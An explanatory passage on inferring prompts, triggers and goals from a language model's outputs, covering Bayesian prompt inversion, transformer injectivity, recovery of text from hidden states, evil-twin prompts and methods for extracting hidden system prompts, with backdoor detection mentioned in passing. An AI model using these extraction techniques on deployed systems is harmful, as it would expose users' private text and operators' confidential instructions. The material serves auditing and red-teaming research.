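# Inferring Inputs from Outputs in Alignment Research: Prompts, Triggers and Goals

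## What does it mean to infer a model's input from its output?

Backward inference, or inversion, means working from a model's output back to the input, context or goal that could have produced it. A language model ordinarily runs in the other direction, taking text from a person and returning more text. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have practical reasons to work backward. For example, a company may have a harmful response but no record of the request behind it, or an evaluator may want to know what would make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave. Researchers call the model they try to invert the forward model.

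### Prompts, probabilities and rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are typically fragments of words. The prompt is the sequence of tokens that the model receives before it starts to write. Part of it usually comes from the user. Another part, the system prompt, is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that both parts can be sensitive, since users type private information and system prompts often contain what makes a product valuable.

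At each step the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from it, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds the token to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

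p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anyone who can run the model and read its probabilities can directly calculate the probability of any response given a prompt, but no such direct calculation gives the probability of a prompt given a response.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward function assigns the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's distribution over responses. The reward r(x, y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. In the training method the survey describes, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and training then shifts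 the policy towards responses that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, inferring a reward function from behaviour that the investigator assumes is aimed at high reward.

### Bayes' rule for prompts

Bayes' rule connects the probability that a model can supply with the probability that an investigator wants:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(x), is how plausible the prompt was before anyone saw the output. The likelihood, p(y | x), is how probable the output is under that prompt. The posterior, p(x | y), is how plausible the prompt is once the output is known. It equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the values for all candidate prompts sum to one.

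Suppose that a model has answered "Roger Federer" and that only three prompts could have produced that answer: the question "Which athlete do you admire?", the instruction "Name a famous tennis player", and a meaningless string of characters.

| Candidate prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Plain instruction | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
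| Meaningless string | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.25 |

Suppose the model receives 1,000 prompts. About 900 are the question, and they yield "Roger Federer" 9 times. The 90 instructions yield it 18 times, and the 10 meaningless strings yield it 9 times, so half of its 36 appearances come from the instruction. An investigator who looked only for the prompt with the highest likelihood would choose the meaningless string and be wrong three times in four. The instruction is the best single guess, but it is still wrong half the time, so reporting it without its probability leaves out important information.

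The answer also depends on where the prior came from. If automated tools are known to send this service many odd strings, a prior of 0.05 for the string may be fairer, with the prior for the ordinary question reduced to 0.86. The string's posterior then rises to about 0.63, making it the best guess. More output can have the same effect. *BayesPO* (2026), which describes a method for finding prompts that fit several examples at once, multiplies the prior by one likelihood for each example. If the same hidden prompt had produced "Roger Federer" on two independent runs, the original priors would give the string a posterior of about 0.69.

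Real searches also tend towards nonsense. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found unintelligible prompts by maximising likelihood, and these elicit behaviour similar to that of natural prompts. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this effect to the missing prior. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, further on general-knowledge questions, then tried to recover the question from the answer in 371 cases. One of their comparison methods, greedy coordinate gradient, swaps tokens to make the answer more probable. It tended to find gibberish prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did.

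Their own method draws samples from the posterior, and the resulting questions are mostly readable. For the answer "Roger Federer", the real question asked who had the most Wimbledon singles titles. The sampled question, "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", is believable and on the right subject but asks something different. A language-model judge ranked the sampled question as the most plausible of four candidates in 329 of the 371 cases. But the judge's instructions rewarded natural wording, so the score measures whether a question is believable rather than whether anybody asked it.

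When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the prior to greedy coordinate gradient and started from random tokens, the search still returned gibberish. The same method did much better when it started from a guess by a model trained to write questions from answers. A strange result can therefore mean that the search got stuck, rather than that the prompt it found is probable.

Bayes' rule is hard to apply exactly because there are so many possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible prompt. Sampling methods avoid this sum by comparing two prompts at a time. The sampler edits the current prompt and calculates the prior times the likelihood for both versions. It then accepts or rejects the edit based on the ratio of the two products, corrected for how likely it is to propose the edit and its reverse.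 The sum cancels out of the ratio because it would divide both products equally.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

An investigator may want to recover the input that somebody actually used. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, treat this as a forensic problem. In their example, a small model trained on children's stories receives the prompt "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and answers "You should be ashamed of yourself". A nonsense string draws exactly the same words from the model. For somebody reconstructing an incident the string is a wrong answer, however reliably it works. Skapars and colleagues therefore want a measure of error that is zero for the original input and above zero for every other input, and matching the output text does not provide one. (Investigators may settle for less than the exact tokens, such as a prompt with the same meaning or the same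 effect.)

They also suggest using the method when there may have been no input at all. If someone publishes an offensive response and attributes it to a company's model without revealing the prompt, the company can search for a prompt that produces the response. If a search method with a good record on similar cases finds none, that is statistical evidence against the accusation, but not proof, because the search may have missed one.

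A different aim is to find any input that would produce the output. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define inversion this way, counting a prompt as correct if its response is close enough to the target under whatever measure of closeness suits the task. Having many answers is an advantage for this aim. For example, one can make a model write "over the lazy dog" by asking it to repeat the phrase or by giving it the start of the familiar sentence about the fox. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use this example to explain why they reward a search for variety as well as for success and fluent prompts. When the three rewards have equal weight, their objective is a standard way of approximating the Bayesian posterior.

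In a forensic investigation, the prior should describe what the particular user was likely to type. A search for failures may use the same mathematics, but its prior describes which inputs are worth the tester's attention. A tester who worries about deliberate attackers might reasonably give meaningless strings more weight.

The remaining aim is to infer the goal behind the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply Bayes' rule to reward functions much as later authors apply it to prompts. The unknown is a reward function R, and the evidence is a series of actions that an agent took in known situations. They assume that the agent is trying to collect as much reward as it can and that it chooses better actions more often. The likelihood of action a in situation s is proportional to

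exp(α × Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the total future reward, with later reward usually discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible. The number α expresses how reliably the agent picks good actions. At zero, the agent acts at random and its behaviour carries no information about its goal. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the observed actions by a prior over reward functions gives the posterior, up to rescaling.

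This posterior is often spread over very different goals. In a four-situation example from Ramachandran and Amir, the same behaviour makes sense whether the reward lies mainly in the first, second or third of the situations that the agent keeps visiting. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. At the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) nonetheless presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to examine the objectives that human feedback instils in a model, and compares it to how people infer one another's intentions from what they do and say.

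These aims suit different kinds of work. An audit of a particular incident needs the input that was actually present, because the finding may decide whether the user, the operator or the developer was at fault. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before others do, needs any input that causes a failure, preferably several kinds. Oversight depends more on goals, since people who supervise a model have to anticipate what it will do in untested situations. An alignment audit, which checks whether training has left a model with an objective its developer did not intend, also looks for a goal, but the auditors may need to find revealing inputs first.

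Treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another can lead to errors. If a red team finds a prompt that produces a dangerous response, it has shown that the model can produce that response, but not that a user who received the same response typed that prompt, or that the model has a dangerous goal.

### Ways to search

One approach is to train an inverse model, which takes an output and generates a prompt. Li and colleagues point out that the training data are easy to make, because researchers can run many prompts through the forward model and then swap each pair so that the response comes first. Suhail and colleagues also reverse the token order, so that the inverse model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next. Ye and colleagues object that such methods usually need very large collections of pairs and may do badly on prompts unlike those in the collection.

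Direct optimisation starts from scratch for each output and improves a candidate prompt step by step. Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot improve one by changing it slightly. Skapars and colleagues instead treat each position in the prompt as a blend of all possible tokens, adjust the blend, and finally choose the token with the largest share. On two-token inputs, their search always found the original within 1,000 steps, whereas 100,000 blind guesses would have covered 0.004% of the possible pairs.

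Researchers can also ask a language model to guess the input, then run the guess through the forward model and compare the result with the known output. In the simplest version, which Ye and colleagues use as a baseline, GPT-4o receives four example outputs with their prompts and proposes a prompt for a new output. More elaborate versions revise the guess over many rounds or train an investigator agent, a language model that searches for inputs that reveal another model's behaviour. Researchers often combine approaches. For example, Nando Tezoh and colleagues started their sampler from a trained model's guess.

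### Levels of access

Which of these methods an investigator can use depends on what the model's owner makes available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, which affect inversion as follows.

| Level | What the investigator has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Prompts sent and responses received | Running a guess and comparing the responses |
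| Probabilities (grey-box) | Also token probabilities or logits, and sometimes limited access to internal states | Measuring how probable the output is under each guess |
| Weights (white-box) | The whole model, including gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the result | Direct optimisation of the prompt |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have text-only access. This is also the weakest form of access. Charnock and colleagues observe that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that text-only methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are trained-in behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Owners have reason to withhold token probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's design.

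Recovering an input depends on how much the investigator knows about the output, as well as on access to the model. Skapars and colleagues had the model's weights throughout their main experiments and varied only how much of the output they used. For inputs of up to three random tokens, with 1,000 search steps, they recovered the exact input in 0.7% of cases from one token of output text and in 16.7% from 100 tokens. Using the full set of logits for a single output token raised this to 99.9%. An investigator who has the model on a local machine but only a screenshot of the response would therefore still struggle to recover the input.

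The meaning of "grey-box" varies between sources. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it, much as Charnock and colleagues do, for access that may include the probability of an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, the prompts and system prompts in force, and records of the tools that an AI agent used, but not to the model's internals. The standard example is a business that runs another company's model. If the business kept the logs, it can look up the prompt instead of inferring it. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and depends on the model's owner for anything more.

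## Does an output determine the input that produced it?

A language model's internal activations almost always determine its input, and in principle so do the exact probabilities it gives to the next token. The text it writes usually does not, because many different prompts can lead to the same words.

### Why activations identify the prompt

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in its input. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's state in the final layer can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from this state alone.

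In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer's map from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost always injective, meaning that no two prompts share a state. This holds even though some steps inside a transformer discard information. One step, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so two lists that differ only by a constant come out the same.

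The theorem requires the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length to be finite. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that most standard components have. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and measures the squared distance between their last-token states:

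h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and r for the last-token state. The two prompts collide when h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, we can choose weights that copy that token's vector into the final state. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make the last position attend to the first position where they differ. A random choice of weights therefore has zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

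Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the possibility that training moves the weights onto a collision. They show that a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Exceptions have to be built in. For example, if an engineer gives two tokens exactly the same vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide.

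Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts through each model and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion pairs. They counted two states as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and no pair was that close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. For the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, this meant about 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions. But even 100,000 prompts are a tiny share of all possible prompts. Von Strauss (2025) says of a similar test in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that finding no collisions supports injectivity in real models but does not prove it.

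### Recovering the prompt from its activations

The theorem guarantees a unique answer but doesn't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and the prompt was "a b". The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one of them, a, reproduces the recorded state. It then keeps a and compares the second hidden states of "a a", "a b" and "a c" with the second recorded state, which matches that of "a b".

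The number of trials needed to recover a prompt is therefore at most its length in tokens times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SipIt usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 3,890 seconds per prompt. An older gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none of the 100 prompts.

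Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a different search on GPT-2 Small, using ten-token prompts. At each position, their method starts with a vector that need not correspond to any token and adjusts it until the model's hidden state matches the recorded one. It then tries the nearest real tokens and keeps the first that reproduces the state. With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised the rate to about 84%, and also raising the candidate limit to 10,000 brought it to 97.5% on 200 prompts. The time per token rose from 15.4 to 27.5 seconds. They also ran SipIt on 100 prompts of the same kind, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, because it tests real tokens throughout the search and stops at the first match.

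The slower method mostly made mistakes on common words such as "the" and "of", whose vectors have many close neighbours. It rarely got names, technical terms or digits wrong, so the most sensitive parts of a prompt may be the easiest to recover. To detect failures without seeing the original text, Słowikowski and Majewski run the recovered tokens through the model and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

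Both methods require the weights that processed the prompt and a hidden state for every position, so an outside auditor with text-only access cannot use them. They are more relevant where activations leave the machine that holds the text, for instance when a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text and should protect it accordingly. The theorem also helps researchers interpret failed attempts to read information from activations. If a tool cannot find some fact about the prompt in the last-token state, the failure is due to the tool, because the state contains that information, though the model may not use it.

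### The effect of rounding

The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision, but computers round numbers. Two distinct states collide if they round to the same values. Von Strauss shows that states stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. In his tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers.

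Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compressed models' weights to 4 bits. These results are compatible because compressing the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes finely graded activations, whereas compressing the activations makes the numbers an investigator has to tell apart less precise.

Random samples of ordinary text may also miss the hardest cases. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared sequences with copies that repeat the last token once more. They proved that the final states of the two versions get closer as the sequence grows, under an assumption about how the model encodes position. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states for a row of ones and the same row with one extra came near the limit of numerical precision at a length of about 50. When the digits varied, this happened at greater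 lengths. Two such prompts may therefore be impossible to tell apart from the stored numbers, even if their states differ in exact arithmetic.

### Next-token distributions

An investigator with grey-box access may see a model's token probabilities but not its activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. As before, it is enough to find one setting of the weights under which two prompts give different probabilities, and the rest of the proof is the same. Two questions that both make "Yes" almost certain will still give slightly different probabilities to thousands of unlikely tokens.

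This result requires the whole distribution at full precision. If a service reports only the five most probable tokens, or rounds to two decimal places, different prompts can produce identical reports. SipIt's left-to-right check also has no equivalent here, because a single distribution at the end of the prompt cannot confirm the first token before moving on to the second. The last hidden state alone has the same problem, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Skapars and colleagues showed with their search that short inputs can still be recovered. Hu and colleagues also use their result to prove that an unlimited supply of responses would identify the system prompt that produced them.

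### Sampled text

A written reply contains only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities the model assigned, so it can lose much of the information in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt can carry 20 × log₂ 32,000, or about 299, bits. If the model answers only "Yes" or "No", its reply carries at most one bit on average. Even if a "Yes" ruled out half of all 20-token prompts, about 6 × 10⁸⁹ would remain.

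Most of those prompts are nonsense, so a good prior narrows the candidates considerably. A longer reply helps too, but only if its wording depends on the parts of the prompt that the investigator wants to recover, and often it does not. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took passages from Wikipedia and had Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continue them by always choosing the most probable token. They then deleted tokens from each passage one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. The passages averaged 39 tokens, and on average 61% of a passage's tokens could be deleted. Because the continuation was the same with or without those tokens, an investigator could restore them only by guessing what such a passage normally contains.

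### Exact, semantic and functional recovery

More than one prompt could usually have produced a given text, so anyone who reports recovering a prompt needs to say what they mean by "recovered". The table gives three possible meanings, using the example prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil."

| Type of recovery | What the investigator finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The very input that the model received, token for token | "Name two ways to aerate soil." |
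| Semantic | An input with the same meaning | "Give two methods of aerating soil." |
| Functional | Any input that makes the model behave the same way | "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" |

The garbled example comes from Melamed and colleagues, who call such strings evil twins. They sampled 100 responses to the real prompt from the open model Vicuna-7B, then searched for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. To measure how closely a candidate x matches the real prompt x*, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

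KL(x* ‖ x) = average of [log p(y | x*) − log p(y | x)]

The average is over responses y that the model gives to the real prompt. The divergence is zero only if the model assigns each response the same probability under both prompts.

The garbled string scores 3.7. Melamed and colleagues also showed the 100 responses to GPT-4 and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scores 19.4. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that a typical response is about 40 times less probable under the garbled string than under the real prompt, and about 270 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. One likely reason is that GPT-4's question leaves out the real prompt's request for two ways, while the garbled string includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

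A readable reconstruction can therefore match the real prompt's function less closely than a string that no person would write. Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the real prompt than the guess itself in about 92% of cases, compared with only about 54% for a search that started from arbitrary tokens. Penalising unnatural wording made the results easier to read but did not improve the match. Even a good twin has a divergence above zero, as the injectivity result suggests, so functional recovery is a matter of degree.

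Later work suggests that these strings carry more meaning than they appear to. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of sentences that two small models could translate back into the originals. They then gave the garbled versions to five other models, with questions in ordinary English about invented people and things. The models answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original sentences and 54% when the researchers just shuffled the original words and added stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the models scored 54% with the garbled versions, 88% with the originals and 27% with the shuffled ones. The search therefore preserved more than a list of keywords, but it had the original sentence to work from, which an investigator would not have.

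Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation. The last token usually led naturally into the continuation, and about 20% of the tokens had no effect on it. Some of the rest were keywords loosely related to the subject, and others were fillers that the researchers could swap for unrelated tokens. For each token that had an effect, they tried 10,000 common replacements. On average, 303 of these left the continuation unchanged, but the median was 15. A string that produces a given continuation is therefore usually one of many that do.

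Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing almost any token in a twin changed its effect. They tried only one replacement, a placeholder, and measured changes in probability, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried many replacements and checked whether the output text stayed the same. Replacing a token can shift the output distribution without changing the most probable text.

### Checking a recovered prompt

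If a search looks for prompts that make an output probable, finding one is weak evidence that anybody used it. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then used several methods to search for a system prompt that would make those numbers probable. Three of the methods returned gibberish that predicted new number lists from the same source better than an empty prompt did, closing roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between the empty prompt and the real one. But none of the 60 gibberish prompts named the animal. When given these prompts, the model chose the animal as its favourite in 7–9% of answers, compared with 98% under the real instruction and 4% with no prompt.

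Testing a candidate on held-out outputs, which the search did not use, is therefore necessary but may not be enough. The gibberish passed on new number lists but failed when the questions changed. Held-out tests are more informative when they cover different subjects and tasks, because a prompt that exploits some feature of the original outputs is less likely to succeed there.

Controls show how much evidence a good result provides. An investigator can plant known prompts and count how many the search recovers, or run the search on outputs produced without a hidden prompt to see what it returns when there is nothing to find. A crude alternative is also a useful baseline. Duan and colleagues tested shuffled sentences and found that scattered keywords alone were enough for 54% of the answers.

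Repeating the search from different starting points can show whether the answer is stable. If the runs return different strings that work equally well, the outputs do not determine the prompt. If some strings work better than others, some runs probably got stuck, as Melamed and colleagues report of their own method. Agreement between runs is more encouraging, but a search that favours certain wording will keep returning it whether or not it is correct.

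Investigators can also try the candidate on other models, since a string that works on only one model may depend on a quirk of that model. Melamed and colleagues entered 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B into a range of other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 of its own and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Success on another model suggests that a string carries usable meaning, but not that it was the original input, because evil twins often transfer too.

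Other kinds of backward inference are ambiguous in similar ways. An inexact copy of a trigger can still activate a backdoor, and different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If two candidate prompts perform alike in every test, more tests of the same kind will not show which one was used. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as server logs, recorded activations or knowledge of what the user was likely to type.

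## How well can a hidden prompt be recovered?

Researchers who can read a small open model's token probabilities can recover about half of short, ordinary prompts word for word. From text alone they recover fewer. With long system prompts, they tend to get the subject right but much of the wording wrong. These results come from inverse models, which researchers train on many pairs of known prompts and outputs. (Users can also try to make a model repeat its own instructions, a separate approach that *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reviews.)

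### Scoring a recovered prompt

Exact match is the percentage of prompts that a method recovers token for token. Token F1 gives credit for partial success and ignores word order. It combines precision, the share of the recovered prompt's tokens that also occur in the original, with recall, the share of the original's tokens that also occur in the recovered prompt:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

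BLEU, a measure from machine translation, takes word order into account. It calculates what share of the recovered prompt's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the original. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the recovered prompt is shorter than the original. Researchers usually report both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a bank gives its assistant the system prompt "Answer questions about our bank accounts politely and in plain English. Never mention fees." If each word counts as one token, two faulty recoveries score as follows.

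| Recovered prompt | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "Never mention fees" | No | 88 | 76 |
| Has "Always mention fees" instead | No | 93 | 81 |

Both recovered prompts miss the one instruction that customers might object to, and the prompt that reverses this instruction scores higher. Token F1 and BLEU weight every word equally, so an auditor cannot tell from a high average score whether the important clause is right.

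### Reading one distribution

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced the first method for recovering prompts from a language model's probabilities. They began by testing whether early words affect later predictions. In each of 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word near the start with a synonym and measured how the model's next-token distributions changed further on. The effect on the most probable tokens faded with distance, but small differences remained among the thousands of improbable ones.

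They then trained an inverse model to use these traces. The model they inverted was Llama-2 7B, which assigns a probability to each of 32,000 tokens. They took the logarithms of these probabilities, split the list into 42 pieces, and used a small network to convert each piece into a vector. These vectors replaced the word vectors that T5, an older text-to-text model, normally takes as input. They trained T5 to write out the prompt from them, using 2.33 million user and system prompts from public collections, with sequences limited to 64 tokens.

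Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 27% of the prompts they had kept out of training, with a token F1 of 78 and a BLEU score of 59. For a version of the same model further trained for chat, they exactly recovered 23%. Many errors preserved the form of a question but changed its names. For example, a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year of *Of Mice and Men* became one about J.D. Salinger, the Pulitzer Prize and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

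### Reading many distributions

A single distribution describes only the first token of the reply. Each further token would add 32,000 numbers to the inverse model's input. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that most of these numbers are redundant.

At each step, the model computes a final hidden state h, which in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. It calculates the score of token i by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights wᵢ and adding up the results, written wᵢ · h. To get probabilities, it exponentiates all the scores and divides them by their total. That total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare token i with a reference token r:

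log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each comparison is a linear equation in the 4,096 unknown numbers of h. With 4,096 independent equations, only one h fits, and h determines all 32,000 probabilities, so about 4,096 comparisons contain all the information in the full distribution. An outsider who doesn't know the weights cannot solve for h, but the comparisons are a fixed linear transformation of h, and an inverse model can learn to use them directly. Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens because some of the equations nearly repeat one another.

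Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), compresses the distribution at each step and passes the whole sequence to T5, which generates the prompt. (A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability.) The researchers trained PILS on the same large collection of prompts for about a week, using four graphics processors.

More steps help because replies tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. In one case, PILS could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". The table compares exact recovery on Llama 2 7B Chat for three kinds of evidence. The text-only figures are for output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) introduced in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*.

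| Test prompts | First distribution only | 64 text replies | Distributions at 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, similar to the training data | 23% | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 60% |
| Requests from a helpfulness and harmlessness collection | 7% | 1% | 13% |

The largest improvement, from 17% to 60%, is therefore specific to code requests. With only one step, PILS recovered 3% of these requests, so nearly all of its success on them came from the later steps. Even with good evidence, PILS can lose details. It recovered "Edit this code snippet in Python to remove any errors and improve readability" as a request to improve readability, with no mention of errors or the programming language.

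The third collection contains many harmful requests. One plausible reason for the low figure is that refusals are similar whatever the user asked. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 35% of these requests from the original Llama 2, which had no chat training, compared with 10% from the chat version.

System messages were also much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues tested one collection of role-playing instructions and one from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots. Token F1 was 38 and 34, compared with 93 for code requests. They attribute the difference to chat training, which discourages models from revealing system messages. Unfamiliar prompts probably contributed too, since training the inverse model on just 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

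### Working from text alone

Most users see only a model's text. When Morris and colleagues trained T5 on single text replies, it recovered no prompts exactly. Later methods recover more from text by collecting more replies, using the target model's weights, or training on more text generated by the target. The results in the table below come from tests by each method's developers, so the columns do not form a ranking.

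| | output2prompt | Invariant latent space | Previous-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text | Text, plus the target model's weights | Text, plus the target's tokenizer for exact recovery |
| Training prompts | 30,000 | 15,000 per collection | 400, after training on text from the target |
| Replies needed per hidden prompt | 64 | 1 for user prompts, 8 for system prompts | 1 |
| Target model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 7B Chat, trained further on each collection | Qwen3-0.6B Chat |
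| Exact match | 21% | 10% | 65% (definition unclear) |
| Token F1 | 80 | 66 | 64 |
| BLEU | 57 | 42 | 63 |

output2prompt encodes each reply separately and gives all the encodings to a model that writes one prompt. This keeps the cost manageable, and training took four hours on one graphics processor. Different replies to the same prompt reveal different parts of it, but the benefit runs out. Going from 64 replies to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point.

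To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to describe itself or suggest questions. A provider would struggle to block these requests without also blocking normal customers.

Ye and colleagues' invariant latent space method uses the target model itself to reconstruct the prompt. A trained encoder converts each reply into vectors, and the target, whose weights stay fixed, uses these vectors and the reply to produce a prompt. Training first teaches the encoder to place replies to the same prompt closer together and replies to different prompts further apart, then to help the target reproduce known prompts. The method matched output2prompt with 20–30% of the training data, probably because the target already contains much of what an inverse model would otherwise have to learn. It requires the target's weights, which outsiders can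 get when a company publishes a model that it also runs as a service.

Its exact recovery rate averages 10% across collections but ranges from 0.4% on one set of varied instructions to 44% on a set of mathematics questions. Many of the mathematics prompts appear to share a standard opening, which makes them easier to guess.

Previous-token prediction, a method from Suhail and colleagues, starts without any collection of prompts. They had the target write a 256-token passage beginning with each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each pass through the vocabulary requires about 38 million tokens of output. They then trained a new inverse model on these passages in reverse, and trained it further on 400 real prompts with the target's replies.

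The reported exact match of 65% is hard to interpret because it is higher than the token F1 of 64. A perfectly recovered prompt has an F1 of 100, so under the usual definitions the average F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of exact matches. At least one of the two measures must be defined differently here. In the same experiment, output2prompt had a much lower F1 of 21 but scored slightly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning.

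Suhail and colleagues can also sample several candidate prompts for one reply. For a reply about researching competitors' prices, they list seven candidates, including the real prompt, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" The others are similar questions, such as which tactics a company could use.

### Judging similarity of meaning

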